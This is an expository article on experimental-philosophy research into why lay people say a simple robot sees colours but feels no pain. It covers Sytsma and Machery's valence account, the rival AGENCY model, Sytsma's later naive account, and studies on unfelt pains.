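# Justin Sytsma's valence account of why people deny robots feelings

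## 2010: people say a simple robot sees red but feels no pain

The valence account is a hypothesis in experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study people's intuitions. On this account, people with little or no training in philosophy ("lay people") accept that a robot can have a mental state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as seeing a colour, but deny that it can have one that feels good or bad, such as pain. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, then both at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed it in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, which they circulated in 2009 and published in 2010.

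They wanted to explain their own finding that lay people who read about a simple robot tended to say it saw red but deny it felt pain, while participants with philosophical training tended to deny both. Sytsma gave up the valence account in 2012 after further experiments, as Reuter notes in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review of the field, but the finding still needs an explanation.

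### Phenomenal consciousness and valence

Philosophers call a mental state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The usual examples are pains, emotions and sensory experiences. Philosophers usually contrast these with beliefs and mental calculations, which are about something but, many think, need not feel like anything. Seeing red and feeling pain both count as phenomenally conscious.

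The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes valence as the good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, aspect of desires, emotions and moods, and counts pain and anger among the states that have it. Reuter calls experiences of colour hedonically neutral, meaning neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Sytsma and Machery's argument depends on this difference between seeing red and feeling pain, which are both phenomenally conscious.

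Many philosophers also hold that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to anyone who has it. David Chalmers calls it "the most central and manifest aspect of our mental lives" (quoted in Sytsma and Machery, *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, 2009). Wyrwa collects similar remarks in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022), including the claim that nearly everybody thinks a hamster has some inner life and a rock has none.

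The claim matters because Chalmers's "hard problem of consciousness" depends on it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* sets out, the problem starts from the thought that a scientist might explain everything the brain does when it discriminates colours, categorises objects or produces reports, and still not explain why experience accompanies any of it. The problem exists only if phenomenal consciousness does, and a common reason for believing in phenomenal consciousness is that each of us can supposedly tell from our own case that it exists.

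Sytsma and Machery saw that this reason has a testable consequence, which Sytsma explains in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*. If simply having experiences such as seeing red and feeling pain is enough to make their phenomenal character obvious, lay people should notice it too, since they have these experiences as often as philosophers do. They should then tend to classify the two states together, and should deny that something sees red or feels pain if they think it lacks phenomenal consciousness.

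Lay people have hardly any special vocabulary for phenomenal consciousness, but they do not need it to say whether a robot sees red or feels pain. In a large corpus of American English, Reuter found about 21,000 uses of "consciousness", roughly 13,000 of them in academic articles and scientific blogs, and the word often means only being awake. Experimenters therefore need to ask about red, pain or anger and look for a pattern in the answers, rather than simply ask whether a robot is phenomenally conscious.

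### From corporations to robots

The first experiments of this kind were about companies. Knobe and Prinz, in *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008), asked people to rate sentences about a fictional Acme Corporation on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). People found it natural to say that a corporation believes, intends or wants something, but much less natural to say that it feels excruciating pain or is getting depressed. Knobe and Prinz concluded that lay people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness but refuse to apply it to corporations because of what corporations are physically made of.

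Sytsma and Machery thought a more ordinary explanation was enough. Someone with no concept of phenomenal consciousness might still find it odd to call a corporation joyful, because a corporation cannot smile, laugh or do the other things that joyful creatures do. To show how strongly facts about what a corporation can do affect ratings, they asked 22 students to rate sentences about Acme's behaviour. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" averaged 6.2, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. Another 51 students rated Knobe and Prinz's original sentences, and the gap was similar. For instance, intending to release a new product averaged 6.5, and feeling excruciating pain averaged 1.6.

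This objection does not apply to one of Knobe and Prinz's results, which compares two sentences about the same corporation. People found it natural to say that Acme "regrets its recent decision" but unnatural to say that it "is feeling regret". The word "feeling" seemed to make the difference, but only the first sentence included what the regret was about. A pair of sentences about being upset had the same flaw. When Sytsma and Machery moved this detail to the sentence with "feeling" in each pair, people found that sentence more natural than the other.

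| Wording | Regret, without "feeling" | Regret, with "feeling" | Upset, without "feeling" | Upset, with "feeling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008: object named only in the sentences without "feeling" | 6.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 2009: object named only in the sentences with "feeling" | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The reversed differences are small, and neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .15 for regret and .059 for upset). The more important result is that the large effect in the other direction disappeared. In a further test, 48 students read a stockbroker's speech that defined depression as a drop in activity in response to a bad situation, which gives time to look for mistakes. Half the versions ended with "Acme Corporation is depressed" and half with "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed", and the means were 4.1 and 4.0. A sample of that size could have missed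 a modest effect of the word "feeling", but probably not one as large as Knobe and Prinz had reported.

Sytsma and Machery wanted to ask people about something that behaves like a person in the relevant situation, so that differences in behaviour could not explain the answers. It also had to differ enough from a person that someone with the concept of phenomenal consciousness would be inclined to deny that it has experiences. A corporation is too different from a person, while the android Data from *Star Trek* is so similar that people might credit it with everything they credit to humans. They chose a simple robot without a human shape, and proposed to check that choice by trying the stories on philosophers. If the robot was well chosen, most philosophers should say that the human sees red and feels pain and that the robot does neither.

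They acknowledged that describing the human and the robot in identical terms did not remove the difficulty. It makes readers less likely to assume that the human in the story can do things the robot cannot, but readers bring their own ideas about robots and might still answer based on that assumption.

### Jimmy and Timmy

The robot, Jimmy, was modeled on Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s. Participants saw a picture that resembled a slimmed-down Shakey. In a later version of the story, which Sytsma reprints, Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Its human counterpart, Timmy, is a normal undergraduate.

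In the 2010 stories, as Wyrwa summarises them, Jimmy the robot or Timmy the student has to find the red box among red, blue and green boxes and put it in front of the door. In the version about seeing, he does so. In the version about pain, the red box gives him an electric shock, and he does not try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the same question about Timmy, on a scale where 1 meant "clearly no", 4 "not sure" and 7 "clearly yes". They also explained their answers in their own words.

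Reuter reports that lay people's mean ratings for the robot were 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. These ratings are more than two and a half points apart, on opposite sides of "not sure", whereas the obviousness claim predicted that both would be low and close together. The study included a human, Timmy, to show that the shock story works as a story about pain, and lay people were willing to ascribe pain to him.

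Participants with philosophical training gave a mean rating of 3.48 when asked whether the robot saw red, well below the lay mean, and they also denied that it felt pain. Sytsma and Machery had expected this pattern from people who use the concept of phenomenal consciousness. But 3.48 is only about half a point below "not sure", so as a group the trained participants leaned towards no without confidently denying that the robot saw anything. According to Wyrwa, a project that re-ran 40 studies in experimental philosophy included this one and again found lay people more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

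### The negative hypothesis and the hard problem

Sytsma and Machery first argued that lay people do not sort mental states into those that are phenomenally conscious and those that are not, and so phenomenal consciousness is not obvious from first-person experience. This negative hypothesis leaves open how lay people do sort mental states. The valence account is one answer to that question. It could be wrong even if the negative hypothesis is right, since lay people might go by some other feature that has nothing to do with phenomenal character.

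The findings have limited consequences for the hard problem. Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, describe them as undermining a common justification for thinking that the hard problem is real. If only people who have studied philosophy notice the thing that needs explaining, nobody can defend its existence by saying that everyone notices it. But phenomenal consciousness might exist without being obvious, and a philosopher might have other grounds for believing in it. Sytsma does argue that there is no such phenomenon in his doctoral dissertation, *Phenomenal Consciousness as Scientific Phenomenon?* (2010), but that argument needs much more than a survey about a robot.

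Philosophers and lay people may differ because, as Reuter suggests, an education in philosophy changes people's intuitions about consciousness. It could also be that people who already doubt that the robot "sees" are more likely to study philosophy. Comparing trained and untrained people at a single point in time cannot settle which is true. The negative hypothesis depends on what lay people say, so assessing it does not require knowing why philosophers disagree with them.

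### The case for valence

Earlier studies did little to show whether people deny robots certain mental states because those states are phenomenally conscious or because they are pleasant or unpleasant. The studies had mostly compared beliefs and intentions with states that have both properties. Knobe's Scientific American article *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* describes an experiment by Bryce Huebner in which people accepted that a humanlike robot believes triangles have three sides but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. Happiness is both phenomenally conscious and pleasant, so either property could explain the refusal. Seeing red is phenomenally conscious but neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so asking about it helped separate the two explanations.

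Sytsma and Machery's route from there to the valence account can be laid out as follows.

1. Seeing red and feeling pain are both phenomenally conscious. Lay people grant Jimmy one and deny it the other, so phenomenal character cannot be what they go by.
2. Pain is unpleasant and seeing red is neutral. Perhaps lay people deny robots whatever is pleasant or unpleasant for the one who has it.
3. If so, they should also deny Jimmy anger, which is unpleasant but is an emotion and not a bodily sensation like pain.
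4. They should also treat states of a single kind differently when only some of them are pleasant or unpleasant.

A follow-up study tested the last two points. Sytsma recounts that lay people did tend to deny that Jimmy felt anger. By itself, this is weak support for the valence account, because it fits equally well with a simple rule that robots perceive but do not feel. The belief that robots have no feelings is also common, and Sytsma says that thinking about it helped suggest the account in the first place.

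The questions about smell are the better test of that rule, because smelling is perception whatever the smell. If lay people simply let robots perceive, they should give the same answer for every smell. Sytsma and Machery asked about banana, which smells pleasant, vomit, which smells unpleasant, and an unfamiliar chemical, which should call up neither reaction. Participants were willing to say that the robot smelled the chemical, which Reuter describes as odourless, but less willing to say that it smelled banana or vomit. Reluctance to think of a robot as suffering would not alone explain these answers, because banana smells pleasant.

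The comparison is imperfect, though, because the neutral smell was also the unfamiliar one. People build machines to detect chemicals, while bananas and vomit are part of ordinary human life. These differences alone, rather than how pleasant the smells were, might make it seem more natural to say that a robot smelled the chemical.

One result in the 2009 data is also awkward for the valence account. Students rated "Acme Corporation is now vividly imagining a purple square" at 1.6, as low as the sentence about excruciating pain, though imagining a purple square is not obviously pleasant or unpleasant. This is limited evidence because the sentence is about a corporation, and Sytsma and Machery had argued that ratings of corporations are a poor guide. Still, a state's being neutral is evidently not enough to make ascribing it sound natural.

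### Explanations that the 2010 data left open

Red and pain differ in more than valence. Reuter points out that pain belongs to the body, whereas colours seem to belong to things outside it, and that pain is far more private than colour. Lay people could be responding to either difference. The smell study makes valence a more attractive explanation than these two, but it does not exclude them, because people may also connect some smells more closely than others with the smeller's body.

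Participants may also have been thinking more about Jimmy, the robot, than about seeing red or feeling pain. Jimmy has a camera and a task that involves colours, but nothing in its job requires it to suffer. People who reason this way would say that it sees red but feels no pain because of what they think such a machine is for. Sytsma and Machery had raised a similar worry about function against Knobe and Prinz, and had admitted that it might also apply to their own study design.

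In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Peressini questions whether people think robots have experiences. Asking people about a robot's experiences may assume that they do think so. Someone who doesn't could still say that Jimmy "sees" red and mean only that it detects the colour. Sytsma replies that participants who meant this could have said so when they explained their answers, but generally did not.

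Wyrwa has a more general complaint about how the study infers people's concepts from their answers. Philosophers count sights, sounds, smells, pains, emotions and often thoughts and mental images as phenomenally conscious. Wyrwa argues that to find out whether lay people recognise what these have in common, an experimenter would have to ask about all of them, and about non-phenomenal mental states too. Seeing red, feeling pain, feeling anger and smelling three substances cover only part of that range. On this view, we can learn a good deal from the 2010 results about how people ascribe particular states to a robot, but much less about whether they have a concept of phenomenal consciousness.

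## 2011 to 2014: the rival AGENCY model and the dispute over what the robot sees

The valence account is about which states people deny to a robot, while its main rival, the AGENCY model, is about what makes people credit anything with a mind at all. Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols (2011) proposed the model in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*. According to the model, a few simple features, such as eyes, automatically dispose people to attribute conscious states to anything that has those features. The disposition covers pleasant, unpleasant and neutral states, so people should at first feel inclined to attribute pain as well as sight to a robot.

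### From a pair of eyes to a mind

In the AGENCY model, the process begins with one of three cues: eyes or other facial features, distinctive motion, or interaction with the surroundings. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, notes that viewers tend not to attribute mental states to animated shapes that travel in a straight line at constant speed. Viewers respond very differently to shapes that change speed and seem to react to one another. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 study used a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and 33 of the 34 people who wrote down what happened described the shapes as if they were agents.

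When an observer notices a cue, they quickly and automatically categorise the thing as an agent. An agent in this sense need not be able to reason about what to do or tell right from wrong, so a frog qualifies. Categorising something as an agent disposes the observer to attribute many kinds of mental state to it, including conscious ones.

A disposition is weaker than a judgment. Adults who watch the film may still feel inclined to think the triangles have minds, but on reflection they reject the idea because they know triangles don't. In the AGENCY model, the fast, specialised process is called the "low road" and slow, general-purpose reflection the "high road".

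In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico (2010) explains that the AGENCY model extends earlier work on infants. The psychologist Susan Johnson had suggested that surface cues lead infants to classify something as an agent, after which they follow its gaze, imitate it and expect it to pursue goals. The AGENCY model adds attributing consciousness to this list. Arico also had experimental grounds for treating conscious states and other mental states together. When people rated sentences such as "McDonalds is feeling upset" and "McDonalds is upset", the word "feeling" made little difference to their ratings, much as Sytsma and Machery had found with their sentences about Acme.

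In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) quote two claims about agents and consciousness from the 2011 paper. The first is that categorising something as an agent is typically sufficient for an inclination to attribute conscious states to it. The second is that it is typically also necessary, at least for a quick and automatic inclination. Before the joint paper appeared, Arico had described it as defending only sufficiency, while personally endorsing necessity as well. The necessity claim is harder to reconcile with the results of the 2011 paper's own experiment.

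### Two seconds to answer

Arico and colleagues used a time limit to get at people's first inclinations. According to Adleberg, participants had two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairings of an entity with an attribute. The entities were mammals, birds, insects, plants, artifacts, vehicles, and moving and non-moving natural objects. The attributes were four feelings (anger, happiness, pain, and pride), hunting, being a living thing, being made of metal, and being coloured white.

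The authors pooled the answers about anger, happiness and pain and compared four kinds of entity. They expected insects to stand out, because only insects typically display the cues.

| Entity | Trials in which people attributed anger, happiness or pain | Speed of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 70% | Slow |
| Plants | 10% | Slow |
| Vehicles | 6% | Faster |
| Moving natural objects | 6% | Faster |

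The reaction times are meant to detect inclinations that people feel but do not act on. Someone who is inclined to say yes but decides against it has to resolve a conflict, which takes time, while someone with no such inclination can say no at once. The model therefore predicts a slow "no" when a person has categorised something as an agent and then overruled the result.

A simpler explanation, though, is that participants might have hesitated over insects because they did not know the answer, without any automatic process pushing them towards yes. Many people are unsure whether an insect can feel pain, while hardly anyone is unsure about a truck. The 70% of positive answers is better evidence that people readily attribute feelings to insects, but it could also reflect what they already believe about animals.

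The task was also a weak test of the cues themselves. Adleberg says the entities were presented as words, while Björnsson and Shepherd say they were presented as pictures. Neither format shows interaction, and words don't show eyes either, so participants must have relied largely on what they knew about ants or trucks, including all the other differences between them.

Plants are a greater difficulty. People rarely said that plants have feelings, but Björnsson and Shepherd report that participants were significantly slower to deny feelings to plants than to vehicles or moving natural objects. Plants have no eyes and do not obviously move or interact in the relevant way. If slow denials are a sign of an automatic inclination, something other than the three cues can produce that inclination, which contradicts the claim of necessity. The claim of sufficiency survives because it allows the inclination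 to have other causes. Being alive is an obvious candidate for such a cause, and throughout the task participants had been answering questions about which things were alive.

The experiment also provides no evidence against the valence account, because anger, happiness, pain and pride all have valence, and it included no neutral conscious state such as seeing red.

### Why people deny Jimmy's pain

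Jimmy should count as an agent on this model. Sytsma points out that the 2010 stories described the robot as moving along a distinctive path and interacting with its surroundings, two of the model's three cues. Readers should therefore have felt inclined to say that Jimmy was in pain when the box shocked it, but lay people mostly denied that it was.

In a study published in 2012, Sytsma and Machery added the missing cue, a face. They described Jimmy either without a face or with one that showed changing expressions on a computer monitor. Lay people still tended to say that Jimmy saw blue and felt no pain, with or without the face.

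Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014), in *You, Robot*, answered that people who fill in a survey have time to reflect, and that reflection can override their first inclination. Adleberg gives the example of a customer who meets R2-D2 from *Star Wars* in a coffee shop. The customer might feel strongly drawn to treat it as an agent, because it moves, beeps in response to events and has a camera like an eye, but would then recall that robots are mechanisms and conclude that it was not conscious. A barista who had never heard of robots would not have that belief, and would probably take R2-D2 to be conscious.

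This defence is consistent with the model, which is about first inclinations, and it also explains the result with the face. But it means that no untimed survey about a robot's pain can count against the model. Asking about Jimmy's pain under time pressure, or measuring how long people take to deny it, would be a better test. It would also help to show people a moving robot, since participants mostly read about Jimmy's cues. Fiala and colleagues do draw on psychological research in which people interact with Roombas (robot vacuum cleaners) and humanoid robots.

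Anyone who appeals to reflection must also explain why people say that Jimmy sees red. Fiala and colleagues expected reflection to make people resist attributing mental states to robots in general, which does not fit the 2010 answers about seeing. They expected this because, in the version Sytsma quotes, it is "a platitude in our culture that robots are incapable of pain or emotion". Sytsma replied that believing this gives people a reason to deny robots pain and emotion, but not sight.

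Björnsson and Shepherd quote a broader version of the platitude from the same chapter, that robots "do not have minds". That would support a general refusal to attribute mental states to robots. But the experiments were partly meant to find out whether lay people believe anything so broad, and participants' answers about seeing red suggest that many do not.

### Does reflection change the answer?

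Sytsma and Machery already had some evidence on this point from answering another critic, who had made nearly the opposite complaint. The philosopher Brian Talbot argued in 2012 that the answers about Jimmy came from fast processing, and that only reflective answers could support the negative hypothesis. Sytsma and Machery replied with three studies, which Sytsma summarises. All three used a revised story in which Jimmy moves a blue box, because a few earlier participants had apparently taken "sees red" as a metaphor.

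In one study, participants read about Jimmy and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. Most participants said that Jimmy saw blue, and their scores on the puzzles did not correlate with their answers about the robot. Another study put the puzzles first, to put people prone to reflection in a reflective frame of mind. Among those who solved at least one puzzle, a majority again said that Jimmy saw blue. In the remaining study, Sytsma and Machery made the story's print hard to read, which earlier research had found to encourage careful thinking, and the majority still said that Jimmy saw blue.

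None of these methods guarantees that a given person reflected on a given question. Solving one puzzle out of three is weak evidence of reflection, and the last study works only if hard-to-read print makes people think harder. Still, if reflection generally led people to deny that robots have mental states, a majority should have denied that the robot sees in at least one of these studies.

Prompting people to reflect left their answers much the same, so Sytsma concluded that the original 2010 answers were probably reflective too, though fast and slow processing might produce the same answers about seeing. All three studies tested judgments about seeing, so they do not show whether people first feel inclined to attribute pain to Jimmy and then overrule themselves.

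### "Saw green" or "detected green"

Fiala and colleagues also attributed the answers about seeing to the 2010 question, which gave people no better word for what Jimmy had done. This explanation resembles Peressini's point that "sees" might mean only "detects".

Their experiment offered better words. Participants read the original story about Jimmy or Timmy, with green as the target colour. They then chose every statement that seemed right from a fixed list, which for Jimmy ran:

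1. Jimmy detected green.
2. Jimmy saw green.
3. Jimmy located the green box.
4. Jimmy identified the green box.
5. Jimmy moved the red box.

Fiala and colleagues used the last statement to catch careless readers, whose answers they excluded. Of the remaining participants, 7 out of 25 (28%) chose "Jimmy saw green", while 16 out of 28 (57%) chose "Timmy saw green". The researchers concluded that the 2010 question had inflated the number of people who seemed to think the robot saw anything.

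Sytsma thought the figures for the human showed a problem with the list. Timmy is an ordinary student who finds a green box by looking, but 43% of participants did not choose the statement that he saw green, and only half chose "Timmy detected green". If the format discouraged people from choosing such obviously true statements about a human, it probably also discouraged them from saying that a robot sees.

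This had several possible causes. The samples were small and not restricted to lay people. The statements about seeing and detecting named only a colour, while the others named a box, and saying that someone saw "green" may sound odd next to statements about "the green box". "Detected" also came before "saw", so participants who thought the two words meant the same thing and suspected that one of the statements must be wrong might have ticked "detected" and skipped "saw".

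These criticisms better explain why both figures are low than why they differ. People who read about Timmy were given the same wording in the same order, but were still twice as likely to choose "saw".

### Sytsma's four studies

Sytsma then ran four studies that removed the suspected problems one at a time. The participants were adult native English speakers with little or no training in philosophy, recruited through the website Philosophical Personality. In the story, Jimmy or Timmy moves the blue box on request, then again on three consecutive days with the boxes shuffled. The table shows the number of participants across both stories, after exclusions.

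| Study | Participants | What changed | Chose "Jimmy saw …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala and colleagues | 53 | | 28% |
| Sytsma, study 1 | 90 | Lay people only; revised story with a blue target | 42% |
| Sytsma, study 2 | 100 | "Saw blue" and "detected blue" became "saw the blue box" and "detected the blue box" | 55% |
| Sytsma, study 3 | 85 | "Saw" moved to the top of the list and "detected" to fourth place | A larger majority than in study 2 |
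| Sytsma, study 4 | 127 | "Detected" removed | 69% |

The figures for studies 2 and 4 follow from Sytsma's reported test statistics, which correspond to 29 of 53 people in study 2 and 44 of 64 in study 4. The rise from 28% to 42% was not statistically significant, but the rise from 28% to 55% was. The share was significantly above one half only in study 4.

Sytsma took this steady rise to confirm that lay people are generally willing to say the robot sees. The studies do suggest that the 28% was a product of the wording, but they are less decisive about what people think when they have a full choice of words. Fiala and colleagues had added "detected" so that people could describe the robot's performance without saying that it saw, so they too would expect more people to choose "saw" once that option was gone. Shaun Nichols, one of the AGENCY authors, had suggested removing it, and Sytsma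 notes that participants could still say that Jimmy "located" or "identified" the box. But both words describe the achievement of finding the right box, and neither describes how the robot picked up its colour.

Study 3 is more informative on this point because most people chose "saw" even though "detected" was still available. But "saw" was now listed first, which could have raised its share, just as the earlier order could have lowered it. Randomizing the order of the statements would have avoided this problem.

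Björnsson and Shepherd call the results of the four studies ambiguous. They point out that participants said the human saw the object more often than they said the robot did, and that the figures for the robot are around 50%. In study 1, 67.5% said that Timmy, the human, saw blue, against 42% for Jimmy, the robot, a gap almost as wide as the one Fiala and colleagues had found. "Around 50%" fits studies 1 and 2 but is too low for study 4. The four studies show that lay people are divided about whether Jimmy sees, with a majority saying he does under most of the wordings.

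### Why both hypotheses could be true

Sytsma concluded that the AGENCY model and the negative hypothesis are compatible. The AGENCY model concerns fast processing. If it is correct, seeing something as an agent disposes people to attribute all kinds of mental states to it, phenomenally conscious or not. Sytsma and Machery's results suggest that slow processing doesn't separate phenomenally conscious states from others either, since people who reflect still say that Jimmy sees but deny that it feels pain. Both points fit the view that phenomenal consciousness is not obvious to ordinary people.

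The valence account could also be true alongside the AGENCY model, but only as a theory of reflective answers. People might be somewhat inclined to attribute both pain and sight to Jimmy, and then on reflection deny it only the states that feel good or bad. The AGENCY model does not explain why they would end up denying pain but not sight. A belief that robots have no feelings would explain it, but the model's claims about eyes, motion and interaction do not imply that belief.

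### Deterministic humanoids

Björnsson and Shepherd tried to extend the AGENCY model from fast reactions to considered answers. They asked people recruited online about a sophisticated humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. Its inner workings were deterministic in one version, so that the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour, and indeterministic in the other, so that behaviour could vary for the same inputs. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the machine probably has a conscious mental life, explained as consciously seeing colours, experiencing emotions and making decisions.

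The deterministic machine averaged 2.54 and the indeterministic one 4.17. The authors suspected the mention of decisions might explain the gap, since people often think determinism rules out real choice. They removed that mention in a second study with 79 participants, and the averages were 2.71 and 3.98. In a third study with 152 participants, the averages were 3.08 and 3.71, a much smaller gap but still statistically significant.

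In two of the studies, Björnsson and Shepherd also varied whether scientists could predict and control the machine, but this made no significant difference to ratings of consciousness in either. In the third study, participants also answered questions about the machine's free will, choices, beliefs and moral knowledge. A statistical comparison of possible causal patterns gave some support to the idea that determinism lowers ratings of consciousness indirectly, by making the machine seem less of an agent. Björnsson and Shepherd conclude that the AGENCY model can help to explain explicit judgments too.

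The support is looser than this suggests, because agency here means free will, deliberate choice and moral responsibility, whereas the AGENCY model needs only the thin kind of agency that a frog has. Both machines also behave almost exactly like humans, so the model's cues are the same in the two versions. Adleberg's thesis suggests another explanation, that people find it hard to think of something as both a mechanism and a conscious being at once. Calling a machine deterministic may simply make it sound more mechanical.

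Even the indeterministic machine scored near or below the midpoint, so on average participants were unsure whether it was conscious or doubted that it was. The statement they rated also combined seeing colours with having emotions, so they could not accept one and reject the other, as lay people had done with Jimmy.

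## 2012: Sytsma gives up the valence account

Sytsma argued against his own valence account in *Revisiting the Valence Account*. He reported new evidence against the idea that people's answers depend on whether a state feels good or bad. He kept the negative hypothesis, but proposed that the answers depend on where people think colours and pains are. Later authors date the article to 2012, but Sytsma posted the preprint in September 2013.

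If valence is the whole explanation, people should be readier to ascribe a neutral state to a robot than an otherwise similar state that is pleasant or unpleasant. Changing other details of the story should also make little difference as long as the state's valence stays the same. Experiments by two other philosophers went against the first prediction, and one of Sytsma's own went against the second.

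### What the robot is for

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan ran two experiments on whether people ascribe experiences of smell and felt emotions to a simple robot. Sytsma and Machery had used the same kinds of state in 2010 to support the valence account. Buckwalter and Phelan found that people's answers depended on what they assumed the robot was built to do, not on whether the state was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral.

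On this explanation, people might readily say that a robot smells vomit if its job is to find and clean up vomit, however unpleasant the smell, but deny that a box-moving robot smells anything. This would also explain the original contrast between red and pain, since Jimmy's job involves colours but not suffering.

Buckwalter and Phelan criticized more than the valence account. They argued that the 2010 answers show what people believe about the robot, not how people classify experiences. Someone can know that swimming and flying are both ways of getting about and still say that a penguin does only one of them. Similarly, lay people might class seeing red and feeling pain together as experiences and still think that Jimmy does only one. If so, the negative hypothesis would lose its main support.

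However, this defence of the philosophers' concept raises a problem. If lay people have that concept and say that Jimmy sees red, they must either believe that a simple machine has visual experiences or use "sees" to mean something other than having an experience. Sytsma and Machery had chosen Jimmy because they expected anyone with the concept to find it implausible that such a machine has visual experiences.

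Sytsma mentions Buckwalter and Phelan's use of Jimmy in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* but does not reply to them there. He no longer needed to defend the valence account, but their explanation also competes with the one he replaced it with.

### The naive account

Sytsma calls his replacement the naive account. It starts from a view of perception that he thinks most people hold without having studied the subject. As Wyrwa summarises this view, an object keeps its colour when it is out of everyone's sight, and an injured limb can likewise contain a pain that its owner does not notice.

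1. Lay people take red to be a quality of the box, which the box has whether or not anyone sees it.
2. They take pain to be a quality of an injured body part, which can be there whether or not anyone feels it.
3. They think of seeing red and feeling pain as ways of perceiving qualities that are already there.
4. The red is on the box, and Jimmy has a camera, so people accept that Jimmy sees it.
5. A pain would have to be in Jimmy's own body, and people doubt that hard metal parts can have pains in them.
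6. So people say that Jimmy sees red and deny that it feels pain.

The valence account attributes the two answers to a difference between the states. In the naive account, people think of red and pain in much the same way, and their answers differ because the red is on a box while the pain would have to be in a robot.

Sytsma tested the fifth step with a story about a human. Susan loses a hand in an accident and gets a replacement, which is later injured. The new hand is robotic, hard and metallic in one version, and bioengineered, soft and fleshy in the other. People ascribed pain to Susan significantly more often when the hand was fleshy.

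The valence account gives no reason to expect this. Pain is unpleasant for the person who has it, and in both versions that person is Susan, a human who nobody doubts can suffer. The material of the hand made a difference even though the kind of state and the person were the same.

But the result does not show that people think of pain as a quality of flesh. Readers may have assumed that a bioengineered hand has working nerves and that a metal one does not. If so, someone who thinks pain is entirely in the mind would give the same answers, because no signal from the metal hand would reach Susan's brain. Buckwalter and Phelan could also say that the two hands suggest different functions, since a fleshy hand sounds like a replacement for everything a natural hand does, including hurting. A story that gave both hands the same sensors and connection to Susan's nerves would rule out these explanations.

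Reuter sees some consensus that what a thing is made of is a central factor in whether people attribute conscious states to it, as Knobe and Prinz had argued about corporations. Reuter names Phelan and Buckwalter as dissenters. The case of Susan's hand fits the majority view, but it fits equally well with a general theory about biological material and with Sytsma's more specific theory about where pains are.

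### Do people think colours are outside the mind?

The evidence is mixed even for the first step of the naive account, which may look like the safest. Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols tested it in 2010 with a story about a human and an alien who look at the same ripe tomato in good light. The human says it is red, and the alien says it is green, not red. Participants could side with the human, side with the alien, or say that there is no fact of the matter. Siding with either counts as realism, the view that the tomato's colour does not depend on who is looking.

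Reuter reports that the answers about colour split almost evenly, 47% to 53%. In parallel stories, 69.1% gave realist answers about the shape of a CD, but only 27.5% did about how a food tastes. People therefore seemed to treat colour as less objective than shape but more objective than taste.

Pendaran Roberts, James Andow and Kelly Schmidtke objected to Cohen and Nichols's methods and ran their own studies. In their first study, 72.3% of participants gave realist answers about colour. Zed Adams and Nat Hansen were more cautious about both sets of results, arguing that tomatoes and other dry, medium-sized objects are a misleading sample and that researchers should also ask about rainbows, mirrors and things in unusual light.

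For the naive account, the answers about ordinary objects matter most, because Jimmy's boxes are the kind of object whose colour people are likely to be realists about. Even if the answers about rainbows show that people have no single theory of colour, they might still be realists about a red box. But if Cohen and Nichols's figures are closer to the truth, about half of lay people do not hold the belief that is supposed to explain why they say Jimmy sees red.

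Another study is relevant to the third step. Philosophers have suggested that people ordinarily think the colour of a surface sometimes causes their visual experience. Roberts and Schmidtke put this to lay people and did not find strong agreement. The naive account is more convincing if people think of colours as something that perceivers pick up, though a person could think that the red is on the box without having any view about how it gets into anyone's experience.

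### Unfelt pains

Most philosophers would reject the second step as a description of pain. They hold that people have a pain if and only if they feel it, so there can be no unfelt or hallucinated pains. Many also think that ordinary people agree. The philosopher Christopher Hill wrote that when he asked people about an injured soldier who has a severe pain without being aware of it, they were all inclined to dismiss the idea as absurd.

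Reuter and Sytsma tested cases like Hill's on larger groups, in 17 studies with more than 1,600 native English speakers. Participants said whether the person had a pain without feeling it or there was no pain, either by choosing between the two descriptions or by answering a yes-or-no question.

| Case | Participants | Accepted an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patient absorbed in a film, book or conversation | 31 | 90.3% |
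| Factory worker with a burned hand who has taken a painkiller | 67 | 67.2% |
| George Orwell, shot in the Spanish Civil War, before his arm began to hurt | 47 | 83.0% |
| Wounded soldiers who report no pain until the battle is over | 57 | 70.2% |
| Wounded soldier who dies without ever feeling pain | 97 | 67.0% |

The case of the soldier who dies answers an objection to the other cases. If someone feels a pain before and after a gap, we naturally speak of one pain that lasted throughout, much as we assume a chair stays in a room while nobody is there. But this soldier never feels the pain, and two thirds of participants still said he had one.

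Reuter and Sytsma also worried about the wording of the painkiller question, which asked whether there was a pain "even though she didn't feel it". The word "it" could imply that there was something to feel. They tried two other wordings, and 62.5% and 70.5% of participants still accepted an unfelt pain.

Direct questions gave a less clear result. Of 204 people asked whether "all", "most", "some" or "no" pains are felt, 46.1% chose "all", the most popular answer. Reuter and Sytsma suspected that participants took this to mean that every pain is felt at some point, so they asked another 106 people how much of the time you feel a pain when you have one. Only 8.5% said all of the time. This probably makes belief in unfelt pains look more common than it is, because people also speak of "having" a pain that comes and goes, such as a bad back.

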